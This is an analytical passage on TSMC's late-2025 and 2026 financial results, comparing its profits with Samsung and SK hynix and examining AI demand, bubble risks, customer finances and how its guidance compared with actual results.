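TSMC's comparable figure is its operating profit of NT$564.90 billion, or US$18.2 billion at the quarter's average exchange rate, which is 30% more than Samsung's. Most headlines gave TSMC's net profit, which Reuters converted to about US$16 billion. Comparing that with Samsung's operating profit would understate TSMC's lead as 14%.

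The table below converts won at about 1,433 per US dollar, the rate behind The Korea Times' figure. The SK hynix results come from TrendForce's *SK hynix Smashes Records in 2025* (2026).

| 4Q25 | Revenue (US$ billion) | Operating profit (US$ billion) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 33.7 | 18.2 | 54.0% |
| Samsung, whole company | 65.5 | 14.0 | 21.4% |
| Samsung, chip division | 30.7 | 11.4 | 37.3% |
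| SK hynix | 22.9 | 13.4 | 58.4% |

The dollar amounts are approximate because they were converted from won at a late-January exchange rate rather than the quarter's average. At the rate used in press reports of the preliminary results, Samsung's operating profit would be about US$13.9 billion. The exchange rate does not affect the margins.

#### Samsung's chip division

Samsung's low overall margin says little about its chips. The division that sells phones, televisions and appliances had revenue of 44.3 trillion won but an operating profit of only 1.3 trillion won, a margin of about 3%. The chip division earned 16.4 trillion won, more than four-fifths of the company's operating profit. (The divisions' revenues add up to more than Samsung's total because they also sell to each other.)

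Samsung's chip division is closer to TSMC in size. TSMC's revenue was about 10% higher than the division's, but its operating profit was about 59% higher. Samsung therefore kept much less of each dollar of chip sales as operating profit, even with phones and appliances excluded.

TSMC and Samsung's chip division still sell mostly different things. Nearly all of the division's profit came from memory, so the record does not show that Samsung had caught up with TSMC in contract chipmaking. Samsung's foundry business, which competes directly with TSMC, was still losing money. TrendForce's *Samsung's Q4 Profit Soars 208% to Record 20 Trillion Won* (2026) cites an estimate that the foundry and a smaller chip-design unit together lost about 800 billion won (roughly US$0.6 billion) in the quarter. Their combined losses had been around 2.5 trillion won a quarter in the first half of 2025.

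#### Why memory profits rose so quickly

Standard memory chips from different makers are largely interchangeable, so their prices rise and fall with supply and demand. The Korea Times reported that prices of older types of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rose 40% to 50% in the fourth quarter.

Price increases of that size raise profit by a much larger percentage. A memory chip that costs $7 to make and sells for $10 earns $3. If its price rises 45% to $14.50 and its cost stays the same, it earns $7.50, two and a half times as much. Operating profit at Samsung's chip division rose similarly, from 0.4 trillion won in the second quarter of 2025 to 7 trillion in the third and 16.4 trillion in the fourth.

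Samsung's profit rose partly because of standard memory prices and partly because it had begun supplying Nvidia with a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator. HBM is one reason AI spending raised profits at the memory makers as well as at TSMC.

Relative to its size, SK hynix gained even more than Samsung's chip division. From the third quarter to the fourth, its revenue rose 34% and its operating profit 68%, so more than 90% of the additional revenue became operating profit. Rising prices can produce that result because they normally add less to costs than selling more chips does.

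TSMC negotiates its prices with customers, so its revenue per wafer does not follow a market price in the same way. In LSEG's transcript of the January call, Huang described TSMC's pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". This approach limits TSMC's gains from a sudden shortage but also offers some protection when a shortage ends.

#### The full year and the outlook for 2026

Over the whole of 2025, TSMC's lead was much larger:

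| 2025 | Operating profit | In US$ billion | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | NT$1,936 billion | 62.2 | 50.8% |
| SK hynix | 47.2 trillion won | about 33 | 48.6% |
| Samsung, whole company | 43.6 trillion won | about 30 | 13.1% |

TSMC earned about twice as much as Samsung over the year, but only 1.3 times as much in the fourth quarter. Its margin was slightly higher than SK hynix's over the year but lower in the fourth quarter. Memory prices rose late in 2025, so the full-year figures understate how much the two South Korean companies had gained on TSMC by December.

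Analysts expected Samsung to continue catching up with TSMC. According to TrendForce, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg projected in January that Samsung's earnings could more than double in 2026 to a record US$60 billion, roughly level with forecasts for TSMC. That figure was too low for TSMC. Its net profit for the first nine months of 2026 would have been about US$62 billion even if its first-quarter profit had only matched the previous quarter's NT$505.74 billion. The January forecasts are therefore a poor guide to which company earned more in 2026.

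## Checking what drove demand: AI, phones and the bubble question

High-performance computing (HPC), the sales category that includes AI chips, accounted for more than three-quarters of TSMC's revenue growth in 2025. But from the third quarter to the fourth, smartphones added more revenue than HPC. Wei told analysts in January that he had checked with cloud companies that their AI demand was real. TSMC's 2026 sales support his view of how much they would buy. It is still unclear whether the buyers will earn enough to keep buying. By October 2026, two of the richest, Alphabet and Meta, were spending more cash than their businesses generated.

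### Revenue by node, product type and region

TSMC's management report splits revenue in three ways, with the node shares covering wafer revenue only.

| | 4Q25 | 3Q25 | 4Q24 | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Node** | | | | | |
| 3-nanometre | 28% | 23% | 26% | 24% | 18% |
| 5-nanometre | 35% | 37% | 34% | 36% | 34% |
| 7-nanometre | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Older nodes | 23% | 26% | 26% | 26% | 31% |
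| **Product type** | | | | | |
| HPC | 55% | 57% | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Smartphones | 32% | 30% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Everything else | 13% | 13% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| **Customer's region** | | | | | |
| North America | 74% | 76% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| China | 9% | 8% | 9% | 9% | 11% |
| Everywhere else | 17% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 19% |

None of these splits isolates AI, because phone and data-centre chips both use the newest nodes, and Apple and Nvidia both count as North American customers. North America supplied about nine-tenths of the revenue growth in 2025, but that figure alone is consistent with either a phone boom or an AI boom.

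The node figures can even be misleading. If wafer revenue grew in line with total revenue, 3-nanometre revenue rose by nearly 30% from the third quarter to the fourth, while 5-nanometre revenue hardly changed. Phone chips, rather than a surge in AI orders, probably account for much of that increase, because smartphone revenue rose 11% in the same period and HPC revenue only 4%. Some data-centre products may also have moved from the older node to the newer one.

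### How much of HPC is AI

Wei said on the January call that AI accelerators made up a "high-teens" percentage of 2025 revenue, according to LSEG's transcript. If that means 17% to 19%, accelerators brought in about US$21 billion to US$23 billion. HPC as a whole made up 58% of revenue, or about US$71 billion. Treating all of that as AI revenue would therefore include nearly US$50 billion from other chips.

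The accelerator figure, by contrast, is too narrow, because an AI data centre also needs networking chips to connect its accelerators and ordinary processors (CPUs) to run alongside them. Wei said in January that AI was causing strong growth in demand for networking chips. In July 2026 he said that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, were also increasing demand for CPUs. AI's share of TSMC's 2025 revenue was therefore between the high teens and 58%, and TSMC did not publish a figure that would narrow the range.

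Wei gave the accelerator share only for the full year, so outsiders cannot tell how much accelerator revenue changed in the fourth quarter.

### Smartphones over a quarter, HPC over a year

TSMC publishes each product type's share of revenue and its growth from the previous quarter. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by the share and the growth rate gives the amount that each type added, in billions of New Taiwan dollars:

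- HPC: 989.92 × 57% × 4% = 22.6
- Smartphones: 989.92 × 30% × 11% = 32.7

Both results are approximate because TSMC rounds its percentages. A share of 57% can be anything from 56.5% to 57.5%, and growth of 4% anything from 3.5% to 4.5%. Allowing for rounding, HPC revenue rose by between NT$19.6 billion and NT$25.6 billion, and smartphone revenue by between NT$30.7 billion and NT$34.7 billion. The ranges do not overlap, so smartphones added more.

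A more obvious method is to multiply each quarter's revenue by the platform's share and subtract. That gives increases of NT$11 billion for HPC and NT$38 billion for smartphones. It is less accurate because the shares are rounded in both quarters, and half a percentage point of revenue is about NT$5 billion. The two methods agree only if HPC added about NT$20 billion to NT$21 billion, near the bottom of the first range.

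Over longer periods the order reverses:

| Period | Added by HPC (NT$ billion) | Added by smartphones (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 3Q25 to 4Q25 | 23 | 33 |
| 4Q24 to 4Q25 | 115 | 31 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 709 | 111 |

The middle row uses the less accurate method because TSMC does not report year-over-year growth by product type. Rounding could move either figure by about NT$10 billion, far too little to change the order.

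The third quarter followed a similar pattern. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the October 2025 call, records flat HPC revenue and a 19% rise in smartphone revenue for that quarter. So most of the NT$115 billion that HPC gained over the year came in the first half of 2025. HPC revenue was also flat in US dollars in the fourth quarter, because its growth of about 4% in New Taiwan dollars matched the change in the exchange rate.

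Phone makers launch many of their most expensive models in the autumn, so comparing revenue with the previous quarter mixes seasonal demand with the trend. Comparing it with a year earlier avoids that problem and proved the better guide to 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, HPC made up 68% of revenue and smartphones 21%, according to the transcript published by 张 in *台积电法说会*. HPC revenue had grown about 68% in US dollars over the year and accounted for nearly all of TSMC's growth.

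### Wei's case that the demand is real

On the January call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan said financial markets were concerned about "a bit of a bubble" and asked what TSMC was hearing from its customers' customers. "I'm also very nervous about it," Wei replied. TSMC was about to invest US$52 billion to US$56 billion, and he said that investing it carelessly would be "a big disaster".

Wei had spent much of the previous three to four months talking to customers and to the cloud service providers, "all of them". He said they showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses grow and improving their financial returns. One large cloud company told him that AI had improved its social media software and kept its customer numbers rising. He also checked the companies' finances and found that "they are very rich". Wei was also confident because AI had helped raise productivity in TSMC's own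 factories.

Laura Chen of Citigroup asked whether data centres would have enough electricity. Wei had asked a cloud company the same question, and it told him it had begun planning its power supply five or six years earlier. He said the cloud companies had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should solve that first. TSMC had also looked at the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and Wei said "so far, so good". He was more worried about electricity for TSMC's own factories in Taiwan.

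Wei was less certain about how long the demand would last. Hariharan had pointed out the upturn was already a little longer than a usual chip cycle. Wei said, "I will tell you the truth - I do not know," about whether the industry could have three, four or five good years in a row. He then said AI demand looked "endless", and TSMC's long-term forecast assumes years of rapid growth.

Wei also did not connect that forecast to how much people use AI. Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked how many tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, TSMC's forecast assumed, and how many gigawatts of data centres its chips could fill. Wei gave no figure for either and admitted he had lost track of token growth. With those numbers, investors could have checked the forecast without relying on what customers say they need.

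### Why honest orders can still be too high

A bubble could form even if every customer is honest about its plans. Wei made part of this argument on TSMC's July 2026 call, according to the company's transcript. He said he believed that every customer was telling him the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are paid to be aggressive. Suppose three cloud companies each plan to win half of a market that needs 100 chips, and each orders 50. Any one of the plans may be reasonable, but they cannot all succeed, and the foundry receives orders for 150 chips when the market needs only 100.

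A shortage gives customers another reason to order more than they need. If a foundry can fill only two-thirds of each order, a customer that needs 100 chips may order 150. Once supply catches up, the customer goes back to ordering 100, so its orders fall by a third even though its needs have not changed.

On the July call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research raised the concern that TSMC's exposure to its five largest customers was becoming "meaningfully larger than at any point in your history". If a few companies place most of the orders, a change of plan by one of them can leave an expensive factory half empty. Wei said he was not worried, because the AI industry had many new players as well as large ones. But new players may not spread the risk if they all depend on the same investors' enthusiasm for AI.

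Fontanelli also noted that some of TSMC's direct customers were financing and investing in AI demand. A chip designer might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which then spends the money on the designer's chips. The designer's sales rise by $10 billion, but no money has come from anyone who uses AI. To TSMC, the resulting wafer order looks like any other. Wei said TSMC itself did not make such arrangements.

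The largest doubt is about returns. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put the additional spending expected in 2026 at US$745 billion and asked whether it would bring in an even greater profit. TSMC's sales cannot settle that question because they come too early. Sean (2026), in *TSMC's record October*, pointed out that chipmakers are paid when the goods ship, while the buyers earn nothing until their data centres have power. TSMC's revenue would therefore rise in a sound boom and, for a while, in a bubble too. Its revenue of NT$586.89 billion for October 2026, up 59.7% from a year earlier, is good evidence of what customers were buying, but it does little to show whether those purchases were sound.

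Hariharan and Fontanelli were asking about these risks, not predicting a collapse. Their questions nevertheless identify what Wei's evidence would have to exclude.

### What Wei's checks can rule out

Wei's conversations with cloud companies make some kinds of false demand unlikely. A company that shows TSMC its plans, finances and power supply is probably not inventing a project, and Wei could compare what all the large buyers told him. Chip design also takes so long that TSMC works with customers at least two to three years before production, so it sees their product plans long before the orders arrive.

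Wei's checks were less likely to catch optimism that TSMC and its customers shared. The cloud companies wanted more of TSMC's capacity, so they had an incentive to show him their most successful uses of AI. Past success also doesn't guarantee the same return on the next investment. If a company's first $10 billion of AI chips earns $3 billion a year by improving its advertising, the next $10 billion may earn much less, because the company has already made the most profitable improvements. Wei gave no figures that would let an outsider distinguish the returns on earlier spending from those on later spending.

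Another risk is that customers buy chips and leave them in storage. On the July call, Wei said TSMC was checking the progress of data-centre buildings, their locations and their racks to make sure its chips did not end up in inventory. TSMC's published inventory, equal to 74 days of sales at cost in the fourth quarter of 2025, would not show such a build-up because it counts only goods that TSMC still holds.

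By October 2026, TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect data-centre construction and power supply in the United States, and Wei reported good results. That is stronger evidence than the cloud companies' assurances about electricity, which he had mainly relied on in January. But while inspectors can confirm that a data centre is being built and will have power, they can't establish that its owner will find enough paying users.

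TSMC remained confident as these worries grew. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported in October that the company saw no sign of slowing demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. TSMC said it had taken the cloud companies' spending, finances and electricity into account. Wei was more careful about the size of the shortage. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, he said that customers kept raising their requests, so TSMC could not tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow. Rising requests could reflect a real shortage or over-ordering.

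On 23 November, amid new market doubts about AI, TSMC executive Cliff Hou attended a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to maintain confidence in the economy. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported his view that short-term swings had not changed the industry's growth trend. His statement adds little evidence, given the meeting's purpose.

### Are the customers still rich?

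Wei's January claim about his customers' finances has become outdated faster than his other claims that month. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Next Web article on a Bloomberg count, puts the future commitments of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at over US$3 trillion, with Alphabet accounting for more than US$1 trillion. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), which covers the same count, adds that Alphabet's commitments were nearly eight times as large as a year earlier and that free cash flow at both Alphabet and Meta had turned negative.

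Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. If operations bring in $100 billion and the company spends $110 billion on data centres, free cash flow is −$10 billion. As at TSMC, the company can still report a large profit because of depreciation, but it has to get the other $10 billion from savings, lenders or investors.

Negative free cash flow therefore does not mean that Alphabet and Meta cannot pay. Both are still among the most profitable companies in the world, and either could restore its cash flow by building less, but that would hurt TSMC. In January, Wei could reason that his largest end customers were paying for AI out of their ordinary income. By October, part of the spending depended on their savings and on others' willingness to fund it, and 박 reported that investors feared higher interest rates would make money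 harder to raise.

Oracle, a smaller cloud company, was the first large technology company whose AI data centres made its free cash flow negative. It expects free cash flow to be positive again by 2028, and plans to use supplier financing and advance payments from customers so that it needs less of its own cash early in a project. The supplier financing is close to the pattern that worried Fontanelli.

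The US$3 trillion figure measures obligations, some under contracts that run for decades, so it is not directly comparable with a year of chip sales. It consists of about US$1.3 trillion in future lease payments and US$1.9 trillion in other purchases, and excludes existing leases and debt. Nearly half of Meta's commitments of more than US$800 billion are for data-centre leases that have not yet started, with payments spread over as long as 30 years. The companies also report their commitments differently. Meta's total includes some consumer hardware, and those of Alphabet and Amazon include content licences.

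Commitments on this scale make a sudden stop in demand for TSMC's chips less likely, since a company that has leased a data centre for decades must pay the rent whether or not it installs chips there. They also make it harder for the buyers to adjust if AI earns less than they hope.

TSMC's accounts show no sign of trouble. Customers took an average of 26 days to pay in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 28 days in the third quarter of 2026. But most of these payments come from chip designers such as Nvidia, so a cloud company in difficulty might cut its orders long before any customer failed to pay TSMC.

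### Memory prices, phones and tariffs

AI also indirectly threatened TSMC's other business, because rising memory prices make phones and PCs more expensive and people may buy fewer of them. In January, Wei told Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley that he expected "very minimal" growth in the number of phones and PCs. But he said TSMC mainly supplied chips for high-end phones, whose buyers are less sensitive to memory prices, and that customers had not changed their behaviour. Asked later about 2027, he said there would be "no impact" on TSMC.

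The results for 2026 support the first answer better than the second. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 4% in the second quarter of 2026 and rose 10% in the third. At 21% of US$46.7 billion, third-quarter smartphone revenue was about US$9.8 billion, compared with about US$9.9 billion a year earlier. Rounding makes that difference meaningless, so the fair conclusion is that phone revenue stopped growing in US dollars while TSMC's total revenue rose 41%. (In New Taiwan dollars, smartphone revenue rose by around 6%, because the currency had weakened.)

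Memory prices may not be the whole explanation. TSMC was short of capacity, and phone and AI chips share the same advanced nodes, so it may have been unable to make as many phone chips as customers wanted. Either way, high-end phones protected TSMC from a sharp fall, as Wei had argued. The damage was clearer in cheaper products. In July, Wei said rising component prices were hurting consumer and price-sensitive markets and that demand for many chips on older nodes was weak. He repeated the warning about consumer markets in October and said TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027.

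Tariffs were the other consumer risk Wei named in January. He did not estimate their effect and promised only that TSMC would be "prudent" in its planning. In July and October, the same part of his prepared remarks mentioned component prices and general economic uncertainty but not tariffs. This suggests that TSMC had become less worried about tariffs, though they may still have had an effect. The regional sales figures can't show whether they did, because sales are grouped by the location of the customer's headquarters.

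### Competition from Intel

Customers can also move their orders to other chipmakers. In January, Chan asked whether TSMC should expect to lose market share. He noted that the US president seemed very happy with Intel's progress and had mentioned possible partnerships between Intel's foundry business and two of TSMC's largest customers, Nvidia and Apple.

Wei called Intel "formidable" but said he was not afraid of it, mainly because changing foundries is slow. A customer needs two to three years to learn a new process and design a product for it, then another one to two years to reach high-volume production. Government or investor money does not remove those steps. In July, when Chan asked again about Intel and Samsung, Wei said choosing a foundry was not like buying milk from another shop.

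The argument is sound for the near term, but it means that TSMC's strong sales in 2026 don't show how serious the threat from Intel is. By Wei's timetable, a customer that began working with Intel in January 2026 would not reach high-volume production there until 2029 to 2031. Any shift to Intel would appear in customers' design decisions years before it affected TSMC's revenue.

Packaging could change sooner. On the July call, two analysts asked about EMIB-T, an Intel packaging method that was attracting interest. Wei welcomed it because TSMC's packaging capacity was so short that it was limiting customers' growth. A chip that Intel packages can still bring TSMC an order for the wafer, and wafers are the larger part of TSMC's business. He rejected the suggestion that success in packaging would lead a rival into wafer production, calling them two different businesses.

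The shortage and TSMC's growing power over its customers both give them reason to look for alternatives. Citing supply-chain sources, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, described that growing power as the more consequential message of the October call. Tesla and SpaceX had already started their own chipmaking project, TeraFab. In October, Wei said TSMC was discussing ways to cooperate with it, provided that TSMC operated the factory.

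## Testing the 2026 growth and margin guidance

TSMC's revenue and margin forecasts of 15 January proved too low. The company first expected revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026, but by October it expected about 44%. Gross margin beat the first-quarter forecast and was still above 66% in the third quarter, after 2-nanometre production had begun to reduce it. The forecasts for 2029 remain untested, although strong sales in 2026 have made the total revenue forecast easier to reach.

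### The forecasts of 15 January

For the first quarter of 2026, TSMC forecast:

- revenue between US$34.6 billion and US$35.8 billion;
- a gross margin between 63% and 65%;
- an operating margin between 54% and 56%.

Both margin forecasts assumed an exchange rate of NT$31.6 per US dollar. The midpoint of the revenue range, US$35.2 billion, was 4% above fourth-quarter revenue and 38% above the figure a year earlier.

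The midpoint of the gross margin guidance, 64%, was 1.7 percentage points above the fourth quarter's result. Huang attributed the expected rise to cost improvement and higher utilisation, partly offset by the cost of overseas factories. He did not mention currency, but the guidance assumed an exchange rate 1.9% above the fourth quarter's average. By his rule of thumb, that difference would add about 0.8 points, nearly half of the rise.

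The longer forecasts were not in the release. Wei and Huang gave them on the call, according to LSEG's transcript:

| Period | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2026 | TSMC's revenue grows by close to 30% in US dollars |
| 2026 | The "Foundry 2.0" industry grows by 14% |
| 2024 to 2029 | TSMC's revenue grows by nearly 25% a year in US dollars |
| 2024 to 2029 | AI accelerator revenue grows at a yearly rate approaching the mid-to-high fifties |
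| "Through the cycle" | Gross margin of 56% or higher, return on equity in the high twenties |

### What growth of close to 30% required

TSMC's 2025 revenue was US$122.4 billion, so 30% growth meant about US$159 billion in 2026. Subtracting the midpoint of the first-quarter guidance left US$123.9 billion, an average of about US$41 billion for each of the last three quarters. Steady growth of about 8% a quarter would have reached that total and taken fourth-quarter revenue to about US$44.6 billion.

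However, the forecast implied that year-over-year revenue growth would slow from 38% in the first quarter to about 28% over the rest of the year, because sales had climbed steeply during 2025.

The industry's 14% growth figure includes TSMC, so comparing it with TSMC's 30% understates the difference between TSMC and its competitors. If the market grew 14% and TSMC grew 30%, competitors' combined revenue would rise by only about 3%, and TSMC's share would increase from 40% to about 46%.

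### The forecasts for 2029

TSMC's revenue was about US$90 billion in 2024. Growth of 25% a year for five years would multiply that by 3.05, to about US$275 billion in 2029.

Revenue grew 35.9% in 2025 and was forecast to grow 30% in 2026, both well above the 25% average. To meet that average, it needed to grow only about 20% a year from 2027 to 2029. If 2026 revenue instead reaches US$176 billion, as TSMC expected in October, about 16% a year is enough. Reading "25% a year" as TSMC's January forecast for 2027 or 2028 therefore overstates what the company predicted.

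The accelerator forecast is harder to convert into dollars because TSMC gives accelerator revenue only as a rounded share of the total. In January 2025, Wei put the share for 2024 at close to the mid-teens. If that means 14% to 15%, accelerators brought in about US$13 billion that year. Growth of 55% to 58% a year multiplies the starting figure by about nine or ten:

| | 2024 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
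| AI accelerators (US$ billion) | 12.6 to 13.5 | 113 to 133 |
| Total revenue (US$ billion) | 90 | 275 |
| Accelerators' share | 14% to 15% | 41% to 48% |

Everything else TSMC sells would have to grow by about 13% to 16% a year.

Accelerator sales had a less favorable start than total revenue. They reached about US$22 billion in 2025, so they would still need to grow by roughly 50% or more in each of the next four years. LSEG's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) records Wei telling analysts in April that growth was now "toward higher 50s". This is a larger change than it might seem, because raising the rate from 55% to 59% over five years adds about 14% to sales in 2029.

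In the same transcript, TSMC defines AI accelerators as the graphics processors (GPUs), custom AI chips and high-bandwidth memory controllers that data centres use to train or run AI models. The definition leaves out CPUs because TSMC cannot tell which server CPUs will go into AI systems. Accelerator sales could therefore fall short of the forecast even if AI brought TSMC more total revenue than it had expected.

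### The forces on gross margin

Huang did not forecast a gross margin for the whole of 2026. He described what would push it up or down:

| Force | Expectation in January | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity utilisation | A moderate increase | Up |
| 3-nanometre chips (N3) | Their margin reaches the company average sometime in 2026 | Up |
| Productivity and flexible use of factories | More wafers from existing plants | Up |
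| 2-nanometre chips (N2) | Dilution of 2 to 3 points over the full year, starting in the second half | Down |
| Overseas factories | Dilution of 2 to 3 points at first, later 3 to 4 | Down |
| Exchange rate | No forecast | Either |

Dilution means a less profitable product or factory lowers the company's average margin. A new node has this effect because its machines are new, so depreciation is high, and the factory's costs are spread over fewer wafers until it is full. Suppose a company has $92 of established sales with a 70% gross margin and $8 of new sales with a 25% margin. Its gross profit is $66.40 on revenue of $100, so the new sales lower the margin by 3.6 points, even though they add $2 of gross profit.

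In January and April, Huang expected 2 to 3 points of dilution from N2 for the full year. In July he expected 3 to 4 points for the second half alone, according to TSMC's transcript. The July forecast is probably slightly better despite the higher numbers. The second half accounted for about 54% of 2026 revenue on the steady path described above, so if N2 had little effect before July, January's forecast was equivalent to about 3.7 to 5.6 points in the second half.

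#### The long-term targets

TSMC's target of a gross margin of 56% or higher "through the cycle" was below the 59.9% it earned in 2025. "Through the cycle" means the target should hold on average across good and bad years, so it is closer to a floor than to a prediction for any one year. The same is true of TSMC's target for return on equity, which is net profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital. TSMC aimed for a return in the high twenties, compared with 35.4% in 2025.

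Analysts have pressed TSMC to aim for higher margins. On the April call, Bruce Lu recalled that the earlier margin target had been 53% "and above", and that Wei had once told him to focus on the "above". Lu asked whether current margins reflected TSMC's full value. Wei answered that customers were partners and that TSMC did not change its prices dramatically. Jim Fontanelli asked whether the very high returns elsewhere in the AI supply chain had changed the company's thinking. Huang said only that long-term planning was continuous and that TSMC would report any change.

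By the third quarter of 2026, gross margin was more than ten points above the 56% target and return on equity was 45.5%. The dilution TSMC has forecast from its overseas factories would not close that gap. If those factories reduced gross margin by 4 points instead of the 2 expected for 2026, it would still be about 64%. A fall to 56% would probably require much lower factory utilization or a sharp rise in the New Taiwan dollar.

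### Forecasts and results in 2026

TSMC forecasts each quarter about two weeks after it begins. Revenue is in billions of US dollars:

| | 1Q26 | 2Q26 | 3Q26 | 4Q26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue forecast | 34.6 to 35.8 | 39.0 to 40.2 | 44.6 to 45.8 | 52.3 to 54.3 |
| **Revenue** | **35.9** | **40.2** | **46.72** | |
| Gross margin forecast | 63% to 65% | 65.5% to 67.5% | 65% to 67% | 65% to 67% |
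| **Gross margin** | **66.2%** | **67.7%** | **66.4%** | |
| Operating margin forecast | 54% to 56% | 56.5% to 58.5% | 56% to 58% | 56.5% to 58.5% |
| **Operating margin** | **58.1%** | **60.3%** | **58.7%** | |
| Assumed price of a US dollar (NT$) | 31.6 | 31.7 | 32.0 | 31.8 |

Eight of the nine results were at or above the top of their range, and the other, third-quarter gross margin, was 0.4 points above the midpoint. Exchange rates contributed little to this. Dividing each quarter's New Taiwan dollar revenue by its US dollar revenue gives average rates of about 31.6, 31.6 and 32.0, almost exactly what TSMC had assumed.

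Two press reports on the October results confuse TSMC's forecasts with its results. The 66.4% gross margin was the third quarter's result, not a lowered forecast as 张 described it, and TSMC's July forecast had a midpoint of 66%. 黃 (2026), in *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看*, called the fourth-quarter margin outlook more conservative than the third quarter's. The fourth-quarter operating margin forecast is below the third quarter's result of 58.7%, but it is half a point above TSMC's forecast for the third quarter, and the gross margin range is the same in both forecasts.

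#### Three increases in the full-year forecast

| Date | Forecast revenue growth in 2026 | Implied revenue (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Close to 30% | About 159 |
| 16 April | Above 30% | More than 159 |
| 16 July | Slightly above 40% | Slightly more than 171 |
| 15 October | About 44% | About 176 |

The April increase in TSMC's growth guidance revealed little about how fast the company expected to grow. With first-quarter revenue of US$35.9 billion and a second-quarter guidance midpoint of US$39.6 billion, TSMC could have reached 30% growth for the year by averaging only US$41.8 billion in the remaining two quarters. If revenue had kept growing 10% a quarter, as TSMC forecast for the second, the year's growth would have been 36%. Sunny Lin of UBS asked how far growth might exceed 30%, and Wei promised to give a more precise number in July.

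October's figure, by contrast, added no information to the fourth-quarter forecast. Revenue in the first three quarters was US$122.8 billion, slightly more than in all of 2025. Adding US$53.3 billion, the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast, gives US$176.1 billion, or growth of 44%. The surprise was the quarterly forecast, which 张 put about 6% above the market's estimate of US$50.35 billion.

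These percentages are all in US dollars, so they are comparable with the third-quarter growth rate of 41.2%, not the 50.9% in New Taiwan dollars that Nordqvist also reports. At the exchange rate TSMC assumed for the fourth quarter, full-year growth would be about 47% in New Taiwan dollars.

#### Where the extra revenue came from

TSMC now expects about US$17 billion more revenue in 2026 than it forecast in January. Compared with steady growth of 8% a quarter, revenue was US$0.7 billion higher in the first quarter, US$2.1 billion higher in the second and US$5.5 billion higher in the third, and is expected to be US$8.7 billion higher in the fourth. The January forecast was close for the first few months but increasingly too low after that.

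TSMC already could not fill all its orders in January, so demand was not the main limit on growth. Wei said then that the year's capital spending would add "almost none" to output in 2026, because a factory takes two to three years to build. The extra revenue therefore had to come from plants that were already running or nearly ready. TSMC could produce more wafers, make more of the expensive ones or raise prices, but it has not said how much each contributed. HPC was again the main source of growth by product type, with revenue rising about 20% in each of the three quarters.

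N2 also grew quickly, from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8%, or roughly US$3 billion, in the third. In January, Huang had declined to forecast its share of revenue, saying only that N2 would be a bigger node than N3 from the start.

### Why margins were higher than January's guidance implied

Subtracting the N2 dilution from 64%, the midpoint of January's first-quarter guidance, gives a second-half gross margin of about 58% to 60% if nothing else changes. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it leaves out the factors Huang had said would raise the margin. Even so, the third-quarter figure of 66.4% was six to eight points higher.

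Much of the improvement came before N2 had a large effect. First-quarter gross margin was 1.2 percentage points above the top of its guidance range, which Huang attributed mainly to higher-than-expected utilisation and better cost improvement. Both factors raised the margin again in the second quarter.

Overseas factories and N2 also probably diluted the margin less than forecast in January. In October, Huang expected overseas factories to reduce the 2026 margin by close to 2 points, the bottom of the original range, and credited the company's larger scale and lower costs. The July forecast for N2 was a reduction of 3 to 4 points, about a point less than the equivalent January forecast. The New Taiwan dollar was weaker than TSMC had assumed in January, but this added only about half a point to the margin.

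N3 may have contributed more than TSMC originally expected. In January, when the company's average margin was about 62%, Huang forecast that N3 would reach the average in the second half. He still expected this in April, although the average had risen to about 66%, as Haas Liu of Bank of America pointed out. N3 therefore had to become considerably more profitable to meet the forecast. Its share of wafer revenue also rose from 25% in the first quarter to 33% in the third, so any improvement in its margin had a larger effect on the company's average.

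Prices are harder to judge. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* reports that in October Wei described pricing as flexible, varying by technology and by where TSMC makes the wafer. Charging more for wafers made in America would pass some of the overseas cost on to customers, but TSMC has not published the amounts.

#### Did the N2 dilution appear?

Gross margin fell on schedule in the third quarter, dropping 1.3 points as N2's share of wafer revenue rose by five points. TSMC said the N2 ramp-up was the main cause, and an analyst quoted in *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因* (蘇, 2026) gave the same explanation.

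The 1.3-point fall combines the dilution from N2 with other changes in margin. If N2 lowered the margin by the 3 to 4 points that TSMC had forecast, other improvements must have added back about 2 to 3 points. TSMC has not published the actual dilution, so outsiders can confirm that N2 lowered the margin, but not by how much.

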